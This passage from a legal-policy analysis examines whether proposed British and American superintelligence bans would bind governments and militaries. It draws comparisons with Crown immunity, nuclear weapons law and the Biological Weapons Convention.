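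The omission may be a mistake. The draft has errors elsewhere. Clause 20 sets the penalty for an offence "under section 13(7)", although that offence is in clause 13(9), and clause 18 refers to a numbered subsection that clause 14 does not have. A single Crown clause for the whole Act would remove the doubt.

Even if the fines applied to ministries, they would have little effect. The maximum for an organisation is £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. A ministry has no turnover in the ordinary sense, so its maximum would be £18 million, which would move from one public account to another. For a continuing offence, a court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be zero for a ministry. A contractor with billions of pounds in revenue could be fined much more for the same project.

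Forfeiture could matter more. After a conviction, the court must order the offender's model weights, code and equipment forfeited to the government, and then destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence. A company would lose its model through forfeiture, but a ministry's model already belongs to the government, so only the destruction order would affect it. However, the presumption protects the Crown's property as well as its staff, so the ministry could argue that the order does not apply to its servers.

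### Crown clauses in other British statutes

Britain already has a weapons ban that covers its own government. Section 37 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, which gives effect to the Chemical Weapons Convention, provides that the Act binds the Crown but that the Crown is not criminally liable for breaching it. Instead, the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, can declare the government's conduct unlawful if someone with an interest in the matter applies. The Act still applies to people in the public service of the Crown as to anyone else, so an official who helped make a chemical weapon could face prosecution.

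Parliament has used this formula in laws that have little to do with weapons. The controlled drugs chapter of the Health Act and Scotland's smoking ban of 2005 have nearly the same wording.

| Law | Does it bind the government? | Can a court convict the government? | Can a court convict officials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban, Health Act 2006 | No | No | No, on government premises |
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Yes, for most duties | No | Yes |
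| Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Yes | No, but it can declare conduct unlawful | Yes |
| ControlAI's draft | Yes, for Parts 2 and 3 | Unclear | Probably |

ControlAI's draft has only the first sentence of this formula. It does not rule out criminal liability for the Crown, so a ministry might itself be guilty of an offence under clause 7. Lady Hale saw no objection in principle to binding the Crown by an Act that imposes criminal liability, though she expected prosecutors to charge individual managers. The draft defines a "person" to include any entity capable of legal liability, which does not clearly include the Crown. If it does, the government would be prosecuting itself, possibly with no penalty available.

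The lack of a declaration procedure is less serious, because anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a court to review unlawful government conduct. But judicial review is expensive and slow, as Lady Hale pointed out in the smoking case, and the claimant would first have to learn that a secret programme existed, most likely from an insider. Clause 24 requires the Home Secretary to set up a whistle-blowing regime, but the promised immunity covers only prosecution under "this Part", not under the Official Secrets Acts.

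Individual officials are the most realistic targets for prosecution. 6KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, explains that the presumption normally protects ministers and Crown servants as well as the Crown itself. According to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, this protection covers only what they do in the course of their duties, and an official who does something the general law forbids is generally acting outside those duties. Since Part 2 binds the Crown, a scientist or officer who ran a forbidden programme could probably go to prison. A defence lawyer would reply that the prison sentence is in Part 4. The same difficulty affects clause 22, which extends guilt to any individual wholly or partly responsible for another person's offence. Clause 22 would otherwise be the obvious way to charge a minister who approved the work. Copying section 37 of the Chemical Weapons Act would settle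 most of these questions.

### One minister inspecting another

If Part 4 did bind the government, the Home Secretary would be responsible for enforcing it. Only the Home Secretary can authorise a "challenge inspection", in which inspectors may enter premises, copy records and test an AI system without the developer watching. The Home Secretary can also suspend work that risks contributing to superintelligence and issue emergency directions lasting up to six months at a time.

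These powers are strong against a company, but using them against the Ministry of Defence would mean the Home Secretary acting against a Cabinet colleague, and the prime minister who appointed both could settle the matter privately. The conflict of interest is greater with MI5, the domestic intelligence service, because it answers to the Home Secretary. Inspectors must also have regard to protecting information whose disclosure would harm national security. This does not bar them from a military site, but it gives a ministry grounds to contest their access to any document.

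The draft allows the Home Secretary to delegate enforcement to a public authority. That could bring in more expertise, but the Home Secretary would remain responsible for the authority's work and could still use the same powers directly. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, would receive the government's full emergency plans for superintelligence but would have no role in inspections. Giving that committee, or a judge, the power to order an inspection of a defence site would make the Crown clauses much more credible.

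### A system the army believes it controls

Clause 3 defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

Suppose the army developed a system that could disable any military network in the world, including Britain's, and believed that it would always obey orders. On a literal reading, the definition covers this system, because "can" and "capabilities" refer to what the system is able to do. Nothing in the clause depends on who operates it or whether it obeys.

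The army would argue that a system under its command strengthens the armed forces and displaces nobody. It could cite the bill's sponsor, Sobel, who told MPs in a speech reported by Pinsent Masons that superintelligence would "not be a tool that we can leverage" and would be "under no one's command". Courts sometimes consult a promoter's statements when a statute is ambiguous, and the army could say that an obedient system is not what Sobel described. He would presumably reply that the army was wrong to think it had control. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal that Sobel supported, defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". That wording would help the army more, giving it a good defence if it could show that its system was unable to escape oversight.

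The army's belief that it could control the system could still matter to intent. A team that sincerely thought it was building an obedient tool might not have intended to develop superintelligence, so a prosecutor would probably try to prove recklessness instead. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in one of the four precursor skills. The prosecutor must then show that a reasonable person with the same expertise would have considered the risk properly or stopped. The court must consider any extra precautions, but not those designed to manage a superintelligence after its creation, so isolating the system from the internet or installing an off switch might not count in the army's favour.

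The army could avoid the offences more easily by having the work done abroad. Clause 38 limits them to activities in the United Kingdom, and a person commits no offence solely through work carried out wholly abroad. The Ministry of Defence would not breach the ban on development by buying a system that an American company had trained in America. But if the ministry chose the objectives and supervised the project from London, a court might find that a substantial part of the organisational work took place in Britain. Using the finished system in Britain would be an offence under clause 9 if it met the definition of superintelligence, but that clause would not cover a less capable frontier model.

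### Prospects and the government's position

The government rejected the bill before Sobel presented it. On the day of his speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a ban but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, and the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without government support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law, though such bills often serve to raise awareness, as MLex notes. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that the government must treat the threat from superintelligence as a national security priority.

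Burnham has put more effort into international rules. At the United Nations General Assembly in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". At home, the government was struggling in October to agree on how far its rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

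On 30 November 2026 Burnham took a firmer line before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said humans must always keep control of AI and warned of a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People must be able to see when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

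The statement does not include a ban on superintelligence or mention military AI. An army could train a frontier model and satisfy the first guardrail as long as it kept the model under control. The last guardrail might even favour the state. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript that the committee member Liam Byrne published, the prime minister wanted developers to concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". A British government would surely count its armed forces among them.

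If ministers introduced their own ban, the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies could seek an exemption before anyone outside government saw the text. Under the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's guidance, whether a bill binds the Crown is a policy decision, and the department in charge must clear any provision affecting the Crown with the rest of central government. ControlAI's draft did not have to go through that process. According to the guidance, bills increasingly bind the Crown unless there is a good reason not to, but Parliament has accepted national security as such a reason before. The Health and Safety at Work Act, for example, lets a minister exempt the Crown from its duties by order "in the interests of the safety of the State".

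## The American superintelligence bill and the Pentagon's separate rules

The American bill forbids more than the British one but is less clear about whether it would bind the government. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its prohibitions apply to any "person", a word that American courts presume does not include the federal government. Congress has also been considering separate bills on military AI, which mostly concern how the armed forces may use AI, not whether they may train it.

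### What the bill would forbid

Sanders and Casar first defined artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced is narrower. It covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

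A second ban would probably affect the military sooner. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include being able to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and being able to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, since its sponsors describe current models as able to hack and to automate research. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories would want several of these abilities, as with the skills listed in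 the British draft.

The American bill is stricter than the British draft because it bans possession. Under the British draft, a ministry could buy a system trained abroad without breaching the ban on development. If the American bill applied to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), the department could not lawfully keep a forbidden model on its servers, wherever the model came from, or pay a university to build one.

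The bill would also pause development of systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued rules. Companies building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. These requirements are hard to apply to government agencies. The Pentagon has no charter that the department could revoke, and an intelligence agency that used its model only internally would not need approval for public deployment.

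The sponsors seem to have been thinking of companies. In his office's 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Neither the announcement nor the summary released with it mentions the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The summary's phrase "no person or entity" does not settle whether the ban would cover them. A definition of "person" that named federal agencies would settle it, because an express definition overrides the presumption that the word excludes the government. Without such a definition, the courts would have to decide.

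### Whether a federal agency is a "person"

The leading recent case is *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2019. Return Mail held a patent on a way of processing undeliverable mail, and sued for compensation after the Postal Service introduced a similar service. The Postal Service then asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent, using a procedure open to any "person" accused of infringement. The Patent Office agreed, but the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Postal Service could not use the procedure, because a federal agency was not a "person" under the law governing it.

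Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, began with the presumption that "person" excludes the government. She cited the Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for words in federal statutes and defines "person" to cover individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies, but not governments. The presumption can be overcome only if the text or context of a law affirmatively shows that Congress meant to include the government. The Postal Service pointed out that agencies can own patents and that other patent provisions clearly use "person" to include them. Sotomayor answered that the patent laws use the word inconsistently, so its meaning elsewhere proved little. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing in part that Congress wanted an efficient way to weed out bad patents and that agencies face infringement claims too.

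Supporters of a superintelligence ban would have to argue from purpose, as Breyer did, that Congress must have meant to cover the army as well as companies. That argument is stronger here than it was for patents, but a court might hesitate to infer that Congress had restricted national defence without mentioning it. Explicit wording would be much safer, and it could be very short. The Clean Air Act, for example, defines "person" to include "any agency, department, or instrumentality of the United States".

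The presumption protects institutions better than it protects the people who work in them. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents had tapped the telephones of suspected liquor smugglers, although under a 1934 statute "no person" could intercept a message and divulge it without the sender's permission. The government argued that these words did not cover federal agents, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It recognised exceptions for laws that would deprive the government of an established right and for laws that would be absurd if applied to officials, such as a speed limit for a police car chasing a criminal. Scientists on a military AI project would presumably compare themselves to the police driver, but the comparison would be hard to sustain if Congress had found that the technology they were building should not exist.

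Wiretapping continued after the ruling. In May 1940 President Roosevelt secretly authorised taps on suspected spies, writing that the Court could not have meant its decision to apply to grave matters of national defence. The Justice Department later argued that the statute allowed agents to intercept messages as long as nobody divulged them outside the government. Under that reading, "no person" still included federal agents, but the statute barely restrained them.

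### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar say their bill's maximum sentence of 20 years is similar to existing penalties for "unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The word "unlawfully" excludes the American government, which develops nuclear weapons lawfully.

The main offence in the Atomic Energy Act, at section 2122 of title 42 of the United States Code, forbids any person to knowingly take part in developing, making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon, "except as provided in section 2121". Section 2121 authorises the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work the Department of Energy has since inherited, to conduct military research and produce atomic weapons. The president must consent to the production at least once a year, and can also authorise the Pentagon to make or acquire the weapons itself. The offence therefore reserves nuclear weapons work for the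 government, continuing a state monopoly that Congress created in 1946. A superintelligence law on the same model would ban everyone except the government from developing superintelligence, with the government's permission set out in a separate section.

But the Atomic Energy Act also shows how to bind the military. Its definition of "person" includes every government agency except the Atomic Energy Commission, so the Pentagon would break the law if it built a bomb without the president's authority under section 2121. To cover every federal agency, drafters of a superintelligence ban could borrow this definition, delete the exception for the Commission and leave out any equivalent of section 2121.

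The nuclear exemption also covers contractors. Private consortia run the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore for the Department of Energy, and their employees can design warheads without breaching section 2122 because they work under the government's authority. Without an equivalent of section 2121, a company training a forbidden model for the Pentagon would be in a weaker position, because the company is a "person" on any reading of the Sanders and Casar bill, even if the Pentagon is not. It would have to argue that the government's freedom to train such a model extended to its contractors.

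The government could also try to do the work on its own computers. El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 accelerator chips, each with a theoretical peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in AI training. A training run that used all the chips at a third of that peak would reach the bill's pause threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about eight days. It would take about 13 months to match the 5×10²⁶ operations used for Grok 4, so the government would probably need many more chips, or a company's data centre, to keep up with the frontier.

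The comparison of prison sentences is also inexact. Breaching section 2122 carries at least 25 years. The 20-year maximum matches the one for a different federal offence, helping a terrorist organisation or a state sponsor of terrorism with a programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

### Why prosecutors would be unlikely to act

Even if the Sanders and Casar bill clearly covered the Pentagon, the Justice Department would have to enforce the bill's criminal penalties. The president appoints and can dismiss the attorney general, who runs that department. The president also commands the armed forces, so a large frontier training programme at the Pentagon would be unlikely to go ahead without White House approval. The attorney general would then have to prosecute people for carrying out the president's own policy.

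A prosecution of the Pentagon itself would also face a constitutional objection, because federal courts decide disputes between genuinely opposed parties and the United States would be on both sides. A fine would have as little effect on the Pentagon as on a British ministry. The bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of a company's charter, does not obviously apply to a department that exists by Act of Congress.

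Prosecutors do sometimes charge federal employees. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian managers in the Army's chemical weapons programme at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, of handling hazardous waste illegally. The appeals court rejected their argument that, as federal employees working at a federal facility, they were not "persons" under the waste law. But the Army had no policy of breaking that law, and a prosecution for bad storage practices did not threaten any programme the president cared about.

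Officials who acted on orders would have more protection, because the Justice Department could approve their work in advance. Its Office of Legal Counsel interprets the law for the executive branch, and prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge someone for relying on its advice. In 2010 the office concluded that a statute making it a crime for an American to kill another American abroad did not prohibit a drone strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda in Yemen, because Congress had not meant to criminalise killings under lawful public authority. A similar opinion could exempt a military AI project from a ban that did not mention the military. A later administration might disagree and bring charges within the usual five-year limit, unless the president had already pardoned those involved.

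The office does not always side with the agencies. In 1994 it advised that a law against destroying civil aircraft applied to American officials who helped Colombia and Peru shoot down suspected drug planes. The Pentagon had already stopped sharing tracking data with the two countries over this concern, and Congress then passed an exemption so the help could resume. A clear ban on frontier training might also restrain the government without any prosecutions, since many government lawyers and engineers would refuse to take part in an obvious crime.

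### Other ways for Congress to restrain the Pentagon

Congress can name the official it wants to restrain instead of relying on the word "person" or on criminal law. In 1993 it barred the secretary of energy from conducting research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The ban also stopped the secretary from arranging for others to do the work, which covered the contractors at the weapons laboratories. Congress repealed it ten years later at the request of the George W. Bush administration. A similar law could bar the secretaries of defense and energy and the heads of the intelligence agencies from conducting or paying for any training run above a set number of operations.

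Congress can also refuse to fund the work. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. Agencies must report violations to Congress, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime, although prosecutors do not appear ever to have charged anyone with it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had broken this law by transferring five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo Bay without giving the required notice. The Pentagon disagreed, and nobody faced charges. The finding still put the violation on the public record, which officials running a secret training programme would want to avoid.

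Exceptions can weaken a funding ban. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The same law let work on some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the *National Journal* reported that parts of the programme had moved, under new names, to a research office linked to the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence agency. A limit on the size of training runs would be harder to evade by renaming a project, if it applied to every agency and had no classified exceptions.

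Someone would then have to check compliance, and the Pentagon's inspector general could do so by examining computing records at classified sites. Each large department has an inspector general, who investigates waste and lawbreaking and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. The defense secretary may block an investigation that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans if this is necessary to protect national security, but Congress receives notice. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025.

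As an easier first step, Congress could require each agency to regularly give the intelligence and armed services committees a classified list of its largest training runs, including those by contractors. The committees could compare the list with the agency's spending on chips and electricity. This would make it riskier for the officials who signed the list to hide a forbidden run, though it would not prevent one.

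A president might argue that limits like these interfere with the powers of the commander-in-chief. The Constitution also gives Congress power to raise and fund armies and make rules for governing them, so this argument would be fairly weak against a general ban on building a type of system. It would be stronger if Congress tried to direct a particular military operation.

### The bills on military AI

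Most of the current proposals on military AI began with worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes a dispute in which Anthropic objected to the possible use of its technology for these purposes, and the Pentagon answered that its guidelines already ruled out the abuses. The Pentagon then ended the company's contract and designated it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued over the designation.

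Partly in response, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) on 17 March 2026. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, the bill would ban AI control of nuclear launches and limit the Pentagon's use of AI to monitor or target people in the United States. Autonomous lethal force would require strict human oversight and a written waiver that only the secretary of defense could grant. The bill also endorses the rapid adoption of AI. By June it had no co-sponsors and had not advanced, according to *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a page on the American Institute of Physics' legislation tracker.

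The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) has a similar focus. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The official title in the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026) refers to the "use" of AI by the Department of Defense. A bill with that title could still contain rules on development, but a cap on training would be surprising.

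Provisions in the annual defence authorisation bill are more likely to become law, because Congress passes that bill every year. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft took up several of the same concerns. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, essentially ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, and ban its use to track or profile people in the United States. These provisions limit only how AI is used, so an agency could train a model of any size and still comply with them all.

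Another Senate bill on defence AI, S. 4697, defines the AI it covers broadly enough to include training. According to the text on GovInfo, it covers any AI "designed, tested, developed, procured, deployed, or used" by the Pentagon or on its behalf. The definition restricts nothing by itself, but Congress could use it to cap the size of military training runs, including those by contractors.

Congress has also begun to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed a Pentagon committee to study progress towards AGI, including by adversaries, as well as its military uses and risks. The bill, S. 2604, never advanced on its own, according to congress.wiki's *Require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial General Intelligence Steering*. But the defence authorisation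 act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, created a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and is due to close at the end of that year.

The steering committee's work includes planning how the Pentagon might adopt AGI and how to govern it. This is the closest thing in American law to a policy on military superintelligence, but it does not limit training. The report could still help people drafting a future ban, since it may show whether the Pentagon expects to buy such systems from companies or develop its own.

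The same act shows that Congress is willing to forbid the Pentagon to use particular AI products it considers a threat. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes the act's prohibition on Chinese and Russian AI systems, which names the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as the first American statutory ban on specific foreign AI products. The Pentagon loses little when a rival's product is banned, because American companies offer better ones, but a ban on frontier training would take away something it has no other way to get.

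The Senate bills and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will lapse if they are not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the Act as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Reason reports that Casar told a podcast in November that the next Congress should prioritize a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He said such a bill might attract Republicans. Exempting the Pentagon could make it easier to pass, but would also leave the military free to pursue recursive self-improvement, which Casar considers too dangerous for companies.

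### Trump's position and the NSA's request

The Trump administration has shown little interest in a ban that would bind its own agencies. On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there, and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. He did not distinguish between companies and the government, but if the aim is to win, a law that stopped American companies would be a reason to move the work into a government laboratory.

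Sanders wants Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence. His bill would require the new AI department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspections would be hard to reconcile with a secret American programme, because the United States could hardly demand access to Chinese military data centres while refusing access to its own.

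An episode in early December 2026 suggests how American intelligence agencies might respond when private AI research affects their work. According to the news site Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

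The reported request resembles self-exemption in that most private researchers would stop while a few could continue in coordination with an intelligence agency. If Congress wrote that arrangement into a ban on frontier training, it would create a contractor route. But the request concerned one field of research and was not a legal ban on training models. The report does not establish that the NSA planned to train a frontier model or wanted an exemption from a future law. The agency also had a plausible protective reason for asking, because it helps secure the government's communications as well as breaking into those of other countries. Publishing a serious weakness before anyone had replaced the vulnerable software could expose banks, hospitals and the military.

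The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed that researchers should disclose such findings carefully, but argued against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will remain within one country or a few laboratories. The NSA has faced this problem before. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials, convened at the agency's urging, recommended that researchers voluntarily send it their cryptography papers before publication. Some did, but the agency had no power to compel the others, and the arrangement did not limit the agency's own secret research.

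## The Biological Weapons Convention and uncapped protective work

A ban that covers the state can still leave the state's laboratories free if it permits work done for an acceptable purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, is one example. It supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. The convention clearly covers armed forces, because its parties are states and its aim was to end their weapons programmes. The difficulty is how article I separates forbidden work from permitted work.

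### Article I

Article I has separate rules for weapons and for biological agents and toxins. A state may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention therefore bans no agent outright, and a culture that is legal in a laboratory that tests vaccines can be illegal in one that fills bombs.

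This spared the drafters from listing every dangerous organism, so the ban automatically covered the products of genetic engineering, which scientists developed soon afterwards. A list would have gone out of date, as a fixed compute threshold does for AI.

The disadvantage is that the rule refers to quantities but sets no maximum amount for any agent and no limit on how dangerous a new strain may be. Each government judges what its own protective work requires, and the convention provides no inspectors to check that judgement. A party that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council. Russia did this in 2022, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation. Even if more members had agreed, the United States could have vetoed the inquiry into its own conduct.

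The rule on weapons is stricter. It bans any weapon, equipment or delivery system "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for other hostile purposes, and it omits the protective wording. On the most natural reading, a state may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but may not build an anthrax bomb to test its shelters. The word "designed" leaves some room for argument, since a government that copies an enemy's bomb can claim to have designed its copy for a test, though the obvious reply is that the bomb's design is hostile whoever copies it.

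### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped create the convention and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971. President Nixon had publicly ended the American programme in November 1969. The Soviet leadership wanted to use genetic engineering to produce strains better suited to warfare than natural ones.

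Much of the programme operated under civilian cover. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production sites. On paper, the others belonged to the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of agriculture and health, or Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical complex. The Federation of American Scientists gives an estimate of 25,000 to 32,000 employees at the programme's peak, and elsewhere cites an estimate of more than 40,000, including 9,000 scientists.

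Article I made this cover plausible, because a civilian institute has good reasons to study dangerous diseases. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries had no right to inspect the site and check this claim.

Outsiders learned the programme's true size from people who had worked in it. According to FAS, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from Biopreparat in 1989, revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and gave further details. That year President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the Soviet programme had violated the convention, and in April he decreed an end to offensive research. Historians quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological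 weapons program* believe that officials did not obey him.

Russia has since effectively withdrawn the admission. According to Zilinskas, high-level officials under Vladimir Putin have claimed that the Soviet programme was strictly defensive and broke no law. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who write that nobody outside knows what has happened in three Russian military facilities since 1992. They think Russia may have kept parts of an offensive programme, though the situation may also be better than people fear.

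The Soviet leadership knew that it was building weapons and would probably have built them under a stricter text too, so the protective wording is not to blame for the breach. The wording did give the leadership an excuse, which lasted for almost two decades because there were no inspectors.

### Three American projects

The American projects are a better test of the convention's wording, because the government's lawyers were trying to stay within it. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed secret research that began under President Clinton and that the Bush administration planned to expand. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) described three projects that different agencies ran without a central system of review.

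The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began Clear Vision in 1997. The CIA feared that other countries were trying to buy a small Soviet-designed germ bomb, and it wanted to know how much damage the bomb could do. After failing to obtain one, the agency had a model built and tested at Battelle, a military contractor. The tests used harmless substitutes for germs, and the model lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.

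CIA lawyers concluded that the convention allowed the project because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of it only after work had started, and a White House lawyer then led a review by several departments that reached the same conclusion. Officials debated the question again after the tests and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Another official said that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". The CIA ended the project in Clinton's last year in office, but was ready to reopen the argument.

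The State Department's reading fits the text better, because the drafters attached the wording about protective purposes only to the rule on agents. The CIA could answer that an incomplete device was not a weapon and was not designed for hostile purposes. No court or international body ever ruled on which reading was correct.

Bacchus was a Pentagon project to build a small germ production plant in the Nevada desert from commercially available parts. Officials told Miller and colleagues that it showed how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. On the day the story appeared, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke gave a slightly different aim in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), saying that the researchers were studying the signs that could reveal such a plant. The plant ran only on harmless substitutes, so Bacchus was probably the easiest of the three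 projects to defend under article I. Even so, the Pentagon did not report it to the White House.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) ran Jefferson, a broader effort to anticipate new biological and chemical threats. In 2001 the agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but never received one. The CIA had drawn up the plan earlier but hesitated because it had no specific report that an enemy was turning the strain into a weapon. Pentagon lawyers approved the DIA's version. Clarke said that the strain had not yet been reproduced and that legal reviews would continue, but that the Pentagon intended to proceed.

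When reporters at the U.S. Department of Defense briefing asked how much of the strain the Pentagon would make, Clarke said the convention allowed "small, limited quantities" and promised to look for a better definition. Article I does not contain those words. A small amount is easier to justify than a large one, but the government would have decided what counted as small.

Clarke also avoided saying whether Russia had complied with the convention when its scientists created the original strain. But *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001) reports that the day after the disclosure, Alexander Gorbovsky of Russia's Munitions Agency said that developing a new strain of anthrax would violate the ban. The Russian scientists had called their own experiment peaceful. Each government could therefore defend its own work while objecting to similar work by the other.

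Some Clinton administration officials had the same worry. They told Miller and colleagues that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had been working on a germ bomb, a production plant and a more potent anthrax strain at the same time. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". He thought some such work could be justified, but that governments should do it openly so other scientists could examine it.

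The government said that many people had examined the research, and Clarke pointed to legal reviews, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress. But former officials said that the White House had not known the full extent of the research, and that nobody had briefed Clinton on it. The lawyers who approved the projects all worked for the executive branch, several of them for the agency that wanted the work done.

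### The protective purpose in American criminal law

The United States implemented the convention in its criminal law through the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, which took effect in 1990. The main offence, in section 175 of title 18, applies to anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, according to the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013).

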